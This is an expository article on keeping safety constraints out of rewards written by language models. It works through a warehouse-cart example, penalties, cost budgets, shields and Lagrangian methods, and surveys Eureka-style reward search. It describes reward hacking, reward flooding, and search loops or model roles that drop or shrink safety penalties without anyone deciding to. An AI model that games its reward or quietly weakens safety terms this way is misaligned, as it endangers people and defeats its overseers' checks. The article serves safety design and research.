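# Keeping safety constraints separate from rewards written by language models

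## Rewards, costs and shields as three places to put a safety rule

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A piece of code called the reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote reward functions by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Language models can now write them, but they make mistakes too, and a mistake in the reward used to train a robot that moves among people can injure someone. One proposed safeguard is to have the language model write only the reward for the task, while people write the safety rules and a mechanism separate from the reward enforces them.

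### Basic terms

At any moment, a cart carrying goods around a warehouse has a *state*, made up of its position, speed and load and the positions of people nearby. When it takes an *action*, such as accelerating, braking or turning, it moves to a new state and receives a number, the *reward*. The cart is the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each such step.

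Training aims at the long run and not just at the next reward. The *return* adds up the rewards over time, usually counting later ones for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on, while γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning searches only for the policy with the highest expected return. A warehouse worker knows without being told that a quick delivery does not excuse a broken ankle, but injuries affect the search only if someone has included them in the reward.

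Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score the designers wrote down but makes the behaviour worse by the standard they had in mind. In one boat-racing game, the agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a formal test. A written reward and the true one are "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Across all policies, including those that choose at random, they proved that a pair of rewards passes only if both rank every policy in the same way or one of them is constant, and a model can learn nothing from a constant reward. The test is strict, as they concede, because a pair fails if optimisation could go wrong somewhere, even if it wouldn't in a particular training run. Still, the result is a good reason not to make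 a safety rule depend on getting the reward exactly right.

### The cart's rule

The cart must never exceed 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person. It earns 10 reward points for each delivery and can take one of two routes. On the fast route, it makes 12 deliveries an hour but breaks the speed rule 3 times an hour. On the slow route, it makes 8 deliveries an hour and never breaks the rule.

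The fast route earns 120 points an hour from deliveries and the slow one earns 80, so a reward that counts only deliveries favours the fast route, which breaks the rule. To enforce the rule, designers can add a penalty to the reward, set a limit on a separate count of violations, or use a device that stops unsafe actions before the motors carry them out.

### Penalty, cost budget or shield

A penalty is the simplest choice. The engineer subtracts points for each violation and trains as before. However, a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, illustrates this problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly.

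*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that a designer cannot calculate before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the agent can do damage while it is still learning. In a toy grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. With only the penalty to restrain it, the agent reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

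The second option counts violations separately from the reward, as a *cost*. A person then sets a *cost budget*, the maximum expected total cost allowed for the policy. The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary Markov decision process with such budgets added. In the car example, OpenAI would have the designer choose an acceptable collision rate at the start. The training algorithm would then raise the fine, now called a *Lagrange multiplier*, until the car meets that rate, so nobody has to guess the fine. If the reward for trips increases, the algorithm can raise the fine to match.

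The budget limits an average. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that a bound on expected total cost is weaker than a requirement that must hold at every step. A cart with a budget of one violation an hour could meet it by going several hours without a violation and then committing several in one hour. The cart's rule contains the word "never", which an average can express only if the budget is zero. The usual cost-based methods also end once they have trained a policy, so a cart in service has no component that checks the behavior it learned. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties in *Position*, but they acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

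A *shield* sits between the policy and the motors and works on actions instead of scores. Its designers compute it from the safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings behave. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing it either before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces only unsafe choices. Control engineers use a similar device called a *safety filter*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for machines in the physical world, divides this filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones.

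The shield's decision does not depend on the reward, so it would block the same actions whether a delivery earned 10 points or 10,000. This protection is only as reliable as the rule and the model behind the shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when engineers estimate the model from data and treat the estimate as exact, statistical errors undermine the guarantee.

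In the original design, the shield operates both during and after training. Engineers can also add a shield to a policy that was trained without one, but this can make the policy fail. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) examines the problem in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The shield's corrections can push the robot into situations that its training demonstrations never covered, where the policy produces unreliable actions and fails at the task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same shield in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering needless corrections.

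| Where the rule sits | Who writes it | When it acts | Can a higher reward buy a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside the reward | Whoever writes the reward, which may be a language model | Training | Yes, once the extra reward exceeds the penalty |
| Separate cost with a budget | People write the cost function and set the budget | Training, in the usual methods | Within the budget, yes. Beyond it, no, provided that training has met the budget; but the limit covers the average, not each moment |
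| Shield present from the start | People write the rule; software builds the shield from it | Training and run time | No, for any action that the shield identifies as unsafe |
| Shield added after training | As above | Run time | No, with the same proviso, though the policy may do its task badly |

### What the language model may edit

In the proposed arrangement, the language model writes the task reward and people write the *constraint set*, which is all the safety rules in force, whether written as costs or as shields. The model can propose any reward for the cart, but it has no write access to the constraint set, so it cannot change the figures of 1 metre per second and 2 metres, the budget or the shield's code.

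One reason to lock safety rules away from the reward code is that language models write and revise many candidate rewards. In Eureka, the best-known such system, a language model drafts reward code and then revises it based on training results. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents a system that needs even less from people. It generates, runs and evaluates candidate rewards from a text description alone, with no human-made measure of success. The average candidate fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one. If each candidate carried its own version of the speed rule, somebody would have to read every version, whereas a single rule in a separate file would need to be read only once.

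Rewards written by language models can themselves be made safer. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, strongly favor such rewards but accept that a language model can produce one that looks plausible and is dangerous. Their remedies include checking the reward with a second model or a formal verifier, restricting it to safe templates, testing extensively in simulation, and requiring human approval for safety-critical changes. These measures all try to catch a bad reward before it does harm, and they are worth having in any case. Keeping safety constraints separate from the reward is meant to protect against a bad reward that they miss.

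Ramirez and colleagues, writing about deep learning in general, give another reason why write access matters. Lowering a penalty relaxes a safety requirement, as raising a limit does, but it looks like routine tuning. A stated limit is either true or false of the system, so others can check it and object when someone loosens it. If a language model revises the cart's reward file after every round of training, and the speed penalty is one line in that file, a revision that halves the penalty looks like every other revision. If the rule is stored where the model cannot write, a person has to relax it, and others can point to the change.

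Ray and colleagues argued for separating safety specifications from task specifications, though their argument did not concern language models. They wanted the "do"s in the reward and the "don't"s in the constraints, partly because they expected the "don't"s to carry over between jobs. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Similarly, the cart's speed rule would still apply if the cart switched from deliveries to restocking shelves, even if a language model wrote an entirely new reward for that job.

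They also took up an objection that applies fully here. Somebody still has to write the constraints, and an error in them can produce an unsafe agent, so constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the constraints. They replied that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and conjectured that safety rules are easier to learn and transfer when they are separate from the task. That may well be right, but it answers only part of the objection. The cart's rule covers only speed near people, so a cart that parks across a fire exit still obeys it.

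### Separate signals, separate enforcement, separate authorship

In this literature, "separate" covers three properties, and a system can have one without the others. Signals are separate when the reward and the violations are recorded as different numbers. Enforcement is separate when a component other than the trained policy can stop an unsafe action. Authorship is separate when whoever writes the reward does not write the safety rules.

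A cost budget can be enforced through the training objective or by a shield. Lagrangian methods start with separate reward and cost signals, but they add the cost to the training objective as a penalty whose weight is adjusted during training, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes. This produces a single policy with no separate check on its actions. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) enforces the same kind of budget with a shield. It adds the remaining risk budget to the state, and the shield adjusts the policy's choices so that the actions stay safe in expectation. The shield relies on a learned estimate of future cost, so the proven bound on expected cost depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

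A separate enforcer can also be learned. In *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many moving parts, the task reward contains no safety term, and a filter overrides the policy when necessary. The filter learns from a stored record of the robot's past experience, including unsafe moments. Signals and enforcement are both separate here, but no person has written down which actions the filter will block, so someone who wants to know whether it would stop the cart beside a child, for example, has to test it.

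Diagrams of these systems tend not to show who wrote each part, but a shared author can make the parts fail together. *Physical AI* says that a separate checker helps only if its constraints are valid, it responds in time, and its ways of failing are sufficiently independent of the policy's. The survey gives the hardware example of a shared power problem, which can threaten components that are otherwise isolated from each other. A shared author can create a similar link in software. Suppose that one language model writes the cart's delivery reward, turns the speed rule into both the cost function and the shield's code, and interprets "person" as someone standing upright. The reward then does not account for a worker kneeling to pick up a dropped box, the cost function does not count speeding past him as a violation, and the shield allows it. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in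 which supposedly independent safeguards fail together from one shared cause.

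## How language models write rewards, and why safety terms inside a reward do not bind

Most systems that use a language model to write rewards descend from Eureka, which researchers at NVIDIA and three American universities published in 2023. Its search loop shows what can happen to a safety rule that is only one term in a reward.

### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, give their system a short description of the task, the source code of the simulated environment without any existing reward, and a *fitness function*, F. The fitness function takes a trained policy and returns a score for how well it does the task. The aim is to find the reward program whose trained policy gets the highest F. The search runs like this:

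1. The language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) reads the task description and the environment code and writes 16 candidate reward programs. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. The system trains a policy in simulation on each program that runs, always with the same training algorithm and settings.
3. It computes F for each policy and picks the candidate with the highest score.
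4. It summarises that candidate's training in text, listing the value of each component of the reward at intervals. The model can then see, for instance, that one penalty never changed.
5. The model reads the best program and the summary and writes 16 revisions. It may change a coefficient, rewrite a term or add a new one.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this per search and five searches per task, generating 400 candidate rewards per task.

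The method became famous in 2023, when Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The tasks covered 10 kinds of robot. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka did at least as well as the experts on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which gives the same percentage. On the nine-task benchmark, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A reviewer therefore can't check a machine-written reward by seeing whether it resembles a familiar one.

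The language model did not write F, which came with the benchmarks. For the 20 two-handed tasks, F recorded only success or failure. Cardenoso and Caarls consider Eureka's main limitation to be that someone still has to define good performance. A safety check of F would start with what it leaves out.

Suppose that F for the warehouse cart is the number of deliveries per hour. One candidate reward gives 10 points per delivery and ignores speed. Another gives the same 10 points but subtracts 20 for each violation of the speed rule. Training on the first produces the fast route, with a fitness of 12, and training on the second produces the slow route, with a fitness of 8. The loop keeps the first and prompts the language model to improve it, so the penalty is lost without anyone deciding to remove it.

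Counting violations in F helps, but F is a single number, so its author must still guess how many deliveries a violation is worth, just as with a penalty. The alternative is to disqualify every policy that breaks the rule, which makes the rule a constraint on the search rather than a term in a score.

### What later systems changed

Eureka trains a policy for every working candidate, which takes a lot of compute. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that reduces this training. In CARD, the language model writes one reward program at a time. CARD trains a policy on the first program straight away, but tests each revised program on recorded attempts at the task before training on it. A reward passes if successful attempts generally earn more per step than failed ones. CARD matched or beat expert-written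 rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. Its test catches rewards that favour failed attempts, but it counts an attempt as successful if the robot completed the task, whether or not it did so safely. If the cart races past a worker and delivers its load, a reward that ranks that attempt highly can still pass.

Two systems from 2026 focus on improving the search. One of them, *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), stores every candidate in a tree and explores it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs that divides effort between promising and neglected branches. The language model also estimates how likely each reward is to produce an expert-level policy, which helps early on, when nearly every candidate has a fitness close to zero. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks and scored seven of them on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly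 on F and 1 is the result of training on the human expert's reward. On those seven, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 with GPT-4o, against 2.00 for Eureka, and 1.70 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, against 0.63. As in Eureka, the evaluation score still came from outside the language model.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, instead prompt the language model in three roles and keep a pool of the five best rewards found so far. An "Explorer" proposes unusual rewards, an "Evolver" combines good ones, and a "Guardian" makes cautious refinements. Across six tasks scored on the same kind of scale, R2E averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka.

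The Guardian's job is to keep training stable, not to protect people near the robot. It looks for oscillating actions and disproportionate reward components, then smooths or rescales them. This could make people less safe, because a penalty for speeding near a person is disproportionately large on purpose, and a Guardian might well scale it down. The Evolver can add safety constraints to a reward as one of its variations. However, a reward enters the pool only if its task performance beats that of the worst reward already there, so a safety term that prevents many deliveries is unlikely to last.

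*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tackles the problem closest to the cart's. It simulates a robot crossing a 12-by-12-metre space among up to 20 walking people. The search starts from a simple reward that gives 10 points for reaching the goal, subtracts 20 for a collision and includes a term meant to reflect progress. The language model can then change the terms and their weights. To save computing time, the system first checks whether candidate rewards rank recorded journeys sensibly, then trains small policies for 8,000 steps each, and trains full policies only in the last three rounds.

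The researchers compared EvoNav with a hand-written reward and with two earlier automated methods, using the same policy architecture and training procedure throughout. In the harder setting, where people may change their destination on the way, they found:

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
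| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav nearly halved the collisions, a real safety gain. The last column measures intrusions, the share of time the robot spent where the system predicted people were about to walk, and every machine-written reward made this much worse. In the easier setting, EvoNav raised it from 3.06 to 8.89. The language model's feedback included this measure during the later stages, and its instructions specified "socially compliant" motion. But nobody had set a maximum for intrusions, so the search could favor rewards that increased them if the success rate also rose. The simulated people never react to the robot, so these figures are a poor guide to real crowds, but they show that reporting a safety measure to the model does not keep that measure within any limit.

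### A safety instruction in the prompt

The main alternative to separation is to tell the language model to include safety terms in the reward. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tried this to move policies from simulation to real robots. In simulation, a robot can often raise its score by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to favour rewards that omit safety terms such as a penalty on motor torque, just as the search for the cart's reward dropped the speed penalty.

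They considered adding safety terms by hand after the search. But somebody would have to define each term, and a term written in isolation may fit badly with the others. If it is too large, the robot becomes too cautious to be useful. They instead added a safety instruction to the task description, asking the model to consider terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task. The model then writes the safety and task terms together and can balance their weights.

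DrEureka tested the result on a small four-legged robot, which had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. The policy from plain Eureka failed to walk at all. A policy trained on DrEureka's reward averaged 1.21 metres per second. The full method adds *domain randomisation*, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy can work on a real floor. The language model also chose the ranges for these properties. Across 16 configurations of these ranges, the robot averaged 1.66 metres per second, and the best configuration reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a reward and ranges designed by people. The improvement from 0 to 1.21 is the best evidence for the safety instruction, because neither of those policies had domain randomisation.

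This approach has produced a good result, and for smoothness and motor wear it may be a better choice than a separate constraint. Much of what people mean by safe movement has no natural threshold. A constraint needs a figure, and nobody knows the exact torque at which a gait becomes too jerky, whereas a reward term can favor smoother movement without one. Safety and performance also help each other here, since a robot that overexerts its motors in simulation may not walk at all in reality. The method takes a few sentences in a prompt and adds no component at run time.

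The cart's rule differs because it has a threshold and a violation endangers someone else. DrEureka's instruction changes which terms the model writes, but the loop still selects rewards by their simulated task score. The main tests measured speed and distance, not how often a robot trained this way would break a stated rule.

In one set of runs, policies trained on a reward with safety terms still behaved dangerously. Ma and colleagues kept DrEureka's reward, including its safety terms, the same as in the successful runs, but let the language model choose the randomisation ranges without telling it which physical conditions the policy could handle. In both versions of the experiment, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way. Many immediately triggered the motor controller's power protection, a cutoff outside the reward that stopped the motors. The researchers write that a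 safe reward is not sufficient for the move to a real robot. When they later had the robot walk outdoors on top of a yoga ball, they used separate controls to limit its speed.

### How machine-written rewards fail

A reward can also fail at its own task, and how it fails matters for any safety term it contains. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards written mainly by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They used nine grid puzzles, in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and four tasks with simulated robots. They compared rewards written in one attempt with rewards the model revised up to three times after short training runs, with hand-written rewards, and with no added reward. Most results average 10 training runs with different random seeds.

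They found two common kinds of failure and a rarer one:

- *Reward flooding*: small payments at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. In a key-and-door puzzle, one program paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.
- *Semantic or API misunderstanding*: the program misreads the environment, for example by using the wrong number for an action or reading a field that the documentation does not mention.
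- *Weak shaping*: the bonuses are too small to guide learning. This was rare and hard to tell apart from training that had failed for some other reason.

Each of these could make the cart's speed penalty ineffective without changing the rule itself. A reward for every metre travelled could outweigh the penalty. A program that used the distance to the nearest shelf instead of the nearest person would apply the penalty in the wrong places. A penalty of a tenth of a point would make no practical difference.

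On the larger key-and-door puzzle, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time without an added reward, 58.3% with a single-attempt reward and 97.6% after revision. On the one puzzle whose listed difficulty included avoiding a hazard, a strip of lava, the agent did worse with an added reward. It succeeded 64.4% of the time without one, 38.2% with a single-attempt reward and 54.4% after revision. The results varied a lot between seeds, so this is only weak evidence that machine-written rewards handle hazards badly.

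Some of these failures came from giving a small model an incomplete prompt. When Wang and colleagues described the environment's interface in full, the API errors disappeared from the programs they evaluated. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, then reached 91.1% and 84.2% on two puzzles at its first attempt. With equally good prompts, it was also unclear whether revising helped, because in a comparison of three models on two puzzles, none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models may therefore write better rewards than the earlier single-attempt figures suggest.

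The study also tested an automatic alarm for reward hacking, which goes off when the average reward is high but the success rate is below 20%. The alarm therefore depends on a measure of success outside the reward. On two running and hopping tasks that had no such measure, it went off in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The alarm would not go off for the cart on the fast route, where the reward and the number of deliveries are both high, even though the cart would break the speed rule three times an hour.

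A more capable model will make fewer coding errors, but a bug-free reward program can still set the wrong penalty for a safety violation.

### When a penalty binds

A penalty *binds* if the policy with the highest total score obeys the rule. Take the cart's two routes again, with 10 points for a delivery and a penalty of 20 for each violation. Counting the points earned in an hour and ignoring discounting, the totals are:

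fast route: 12 × 10 − 3 × 20 = 60

slow route: 8 × 10 − 0 × 20 = 80

The slow route wins, so the penalty works. Now suppose that training is sluggish and the language model raises the delivery reward from 10 to 50 to provide a stronger signal. It leaves the penalty alone:

fast route: 12 × 50 − 3 × 20 = 540

slow route: 8 × 50 − 0 × 20 = 400

The fast route earns the higher reward, and the cart speeds past people again. Someone comparing the two versions of the file would find the safety line unchanged.

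If r is the delivery reward and p is the penalty, the slow route scores higher only when 8r > 12r − 3p, or p > 4r/3. The penalty therefore has to exceed 13.3 points for a delivery reward of 10, and 66.7 points for a reward of 50. A penalty of 20 stops working once a delivery earns more than 15 points, so even a modest increase in the delivery reward would be enough to make the slow route score lower.

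The same reasoning covers any number of policies. Let R(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π and C(π) its expected number of violations, and let π₀ be the best policy that never breaks the rule. The penalty binds if, for every policy π that does break it,

p > (R(π) − R(π₀)) / C(π)

The penalty must exceed the largest gain in task reward per violation that any policy can achieve. This threshold depends on the task reward, so anyone who can edit that reward can change how large the penalty needs to be.

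The condition also has to hold for policies that nobody has thought of. Suppose training produces a third route, on which the cart slows down for people everywhere except at one blind corner. The cart then makes 11 deliveries an hour and breaks the rule once. With the original point values, it earns 110 − 20 = 90 points, which beats the slow route's 80. The penalty of 20 was large enough to rule out the fast route but not this one, which has fewer violations but gains more deliveries from each.

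For any one fixed reward, the engineer could in principle set a penalty large enough to keep the cart from breaking the rule, as long as the cart has a finite number of policies to choose from and at least one of them never breaks the rule. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the fast route would overtake the slow one only if a delivery earned more than 750 points.

When the cart starts learning under this penalty, it moves more or less at random and often breaks the rule. If it loses 1,000 points for each violation, the easiest way to improve its score is to stand still, which earns 0. Ray and colleagues' warning about overly severe penalties applies here, as does the concern about overcautious robots in DrEureka. In an automated search, a parked cart makes no deliveries, so its fitness is 0, and the loop will either discard the reward or prompt the language model to fix it. The obvious fix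 is to cut the penalty. The instructions in such systems can also encourage smaller penalties. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tell the model to keep the size of rewards bounded and not to penalise reasonable detours too heavily.

The objection is stronger if a person writes the penalty, stores it where the language model can't edit it, and caps the machine-written reward. Suppose the reward program gives between 0 and B points an hour, and each violation subtracts a fixed penalty p. A cart that obeys the rule scores at least 0, even if it only stands still, so the best policy must also score at least 0. That policy collects at most B points an hour, so its expected penalties can't exceed B an hour, and its expected number of violations is at most B/p an hour. With a cap of 1,000 points an hour and a penalty of 10,000, the best policy averages at most one violation every ten hours, whatever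 the language model writes.

This guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find when the values differ so much in size. It also holds only because people, rather than the language model, set both the penalty and the cap, which is already separate authorship. They could instead set a limit of zero violations and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty weight.

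## Limits on expected cost in constrained reinforcement learning

The definition of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of a cost budget, shows what a language model can and cannot change by rewriting the reward.

### The set of permitted policies

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a CMDP by adding two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost function, which gives a number for each step just as the reward does, and a limit d. (A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but the cart needs only one.) Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let J_C(π) be its expected total cost:

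J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The permitted policies, which the field calls *feasible*, form the set

Π_C = { π : J_C(π) ≤ d }

and the task is to find the policy in Π_C with the highest J(π).

Whether a policy belongs to Π_C depends on the cost function, the budget and how the world responds to the agent's actions, not on the reward. A language model that rewrites the delivery reward can therefore change which policy in the set scores highest, but it cannot add a policy to the set. With a fixed penalty, a rewritten reward can make a policy outside the set score highest, because the penalty needed to rule out a policy grows with the reward.

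This is true of the problem as people define it, but training only approximates the solution and can return a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

### The cart with a budget of 0.6

The cart's real rule needs a budget of zero, which permits only the slow route. A looser budget shows the mechanism better, so suppose that the warehouse allows an average of 0.6 violations an hour. Suppose also that the cart picks its route at random at the start of each hour and takes the fast one with probability q. Its hourly averages are:

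violations: 3q

deliveries: 12q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 4q

The budget requires 3q ≤ 0.6, so q can be at most 0.2. More time on the fast route means more deliveries, so the best permitted policy takes it 20% of the time, making 8.8 deliveries and earning 88 points an hour. If the language model raises the reward for a delivery from 10 points to 50, the same policy earns 440 points an hour and is still the best one permitted.

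### The Lagrangian

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one number and has no place for a limit. The Lagrangian method gets around this by combining the reward and the limit in a single expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a nonnegative weight on that amount. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy is over budget, increasing λ lowers L without bound. If it is within budget, L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves only the reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within the budget.

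For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. This works because costs add up over time in the same way as rewards. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as one reason limits on expected cost are popular.

For the cart,

L = 10(8 + 4q) − λ(3q − 0.6) = 80 + 0.6λ + (40 − 3λ)q

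If λ is below 40/3, or about 13.3, the last term is positive and the cart does best by always taking the fast route. If λ is above 40/3, it does best by never taking it. At exactly 40/3, every mixture gets the same score, and the budget sets the share of time on the fast route at 20%. With a delivery reward of 50, the last term becomes (200 − 3λ)q and the multiplier settles at about 66.7. Both the reward and the multiplier are then five times as large, but the cart still spends 20% of its time on the fast route.

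### Finding the multiplier

The algorithm does not know in advance that the answer is 13.3. It starts with a guess and corrects it after each round of training. Achiam and colleagues give the usual update, in which α is a step size:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

Suppose λ starts at 10, α is 1, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ. At 10, the cart always takes the fast route and commits 3 violations an hour, so λ rises by 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, to 12.4. The cart still takes the fast route at 12.4, and λ rises to 14.8. Now the slow route is better, so violations stop and λ falls by 0.6 a round, to 14.2, 13.6 and then 13.0. At 13.0 the cart goes back to the fast route, and λ rises to 15.4.

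From then on, one round on the fast route is followed by four on the slow one, repeatedly. The average is exactly 0.6 violations an hour, but no single round produces the 20% mixture. If training stops after a fast round, the cart breaks the rule at five times the permitted rate.

Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which reduces these swings but often doesn't eliminate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. Researchers have borrowed remedies from control engineering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PID Lagrangian methods add terms to the update to reduce oscillation and overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the whole training process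 as a control loop that regulates the cost, and includes an estimate of outside disturbances.

A rewritten reward can make the adjustment period much longer. Suppose λ has come down to 13.0 when the language model raises the delivery reward to 50. The cart now takes the fast route until λ passes 66.7, and λ rises by only 2.4 a round, so the cart spends 23 rounds at five times its budget. During those rounds the cart is outside the set of permitted policies, even though that set hasn't changed. This wastes computing time in simulation, but it would endanger people on a warehouse floor.

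Achiam and colleagues saw a similar effect with a simulated four-legged robot. The multiplier method kept the robot roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not adjust quickly enough. Starting with a very high multiplier is not a general solution. In their simplest environments, an initial value of 1,000 kept the agent within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

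### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) so that every policy during training, not only the final one, would at least nearly satisfy the cost limit. CPO runs the current policy and uses the results to estimate how small changes would affect both reward and cost. It considers only policies that behave much like the current one, called the *trust region*, because the estimates become less reliable further away. Among the policies in that region whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If there is no such policy, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

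CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each step, so a change in the reward doesn't leave it with an outdated value to correct. In the tests, simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the ordinary multiplier method often overshot or undershot. The researchers also tried fixed penalties. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge violations, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

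CPO's guarantee is looser than these results suggest. If the current policy is feasible and the algorithm solves each step exactly, the next policy's expected cost satisfies

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, across all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. The practical version also replaces the exact step with an approximation, so Achiam and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin to the cost.

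### What an average permits

An optimiser uses the whole budget whenever violations increase reward. Suppose training discovers the blind-corner route, with 11 deliveries and one violation an hour. The best policy now takes that route 60% of the time and the slow route otherwise. It makes 9.8 deliveries an hour, the multiplier settles at 30, and the cart still commits 0.6 violations an hour. The budget has limited violations on a route that nobody foresaw, which the earlier penalty of 20 failed to do. But the discovery has only increased deliveries, and the warehouse is no safer. Whoever sets a budget should therefore expect that many violations, and not treat the figure as a margin for bad luck.

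A limit on the average also allows violations to cluster, even 600 in a single hour out of a thousand hours. Some other types of constraint rule this out. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, and the table applies five of the main ideas to an eight-hour shift. Each hour is one step, on the assumption that every hour on the fast route brings exactly three violations.

| Type of constraint | Example for the cart | Does the 20% mixture meet it? |
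|---|---|---|
| Expected total | An average of at most 4.8 violations a shift | Yes |
| Expected, per step | An average of at most 0.6 violations in each hour of the shift | Yes, if the cart draws its route afresh every hour |
| Chance | At most a 5% chance of any violation during a shift | No, the chance is 83% |
| Almost-sure total | Never more than 4.8 violations in any shift | No, about half of all shifts have six or more |
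| Almost-sure, per step | No violation in any hour | No, only the slow route does |

"Almost sure" means with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues write each of these constraints as a condition on the policy that depends on the safety specification and the environment, so a new reward cannot enlarge the set of policies that any of them permits.

An expected-cost limit can replace a chance constraint because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 violations a shift therefore guarantees at most a 5% chance of any violation in a shift. This limit is strict, allowing the cart only one hour on the fast route in every 60 shifts. A 5% chance constraint does not keep the expected number of violations to 0.05, because once the cart has broken the rule in a shift, further violations in that shift do not count against the limit.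 The best policy under this constraint would take the fast route for all eight hours in one shift out of 20, committing 24 violations each time.

A hard cap on the total avoids both problems but needs a policy with memory. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show why with a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. An agent can go left, which earns reward but causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. The best policy goes left until the total damage reaches the cap, then goes right. An agent that cannot remember how often it has gone left can stay safe only by going right immediately, which earns the least reward.

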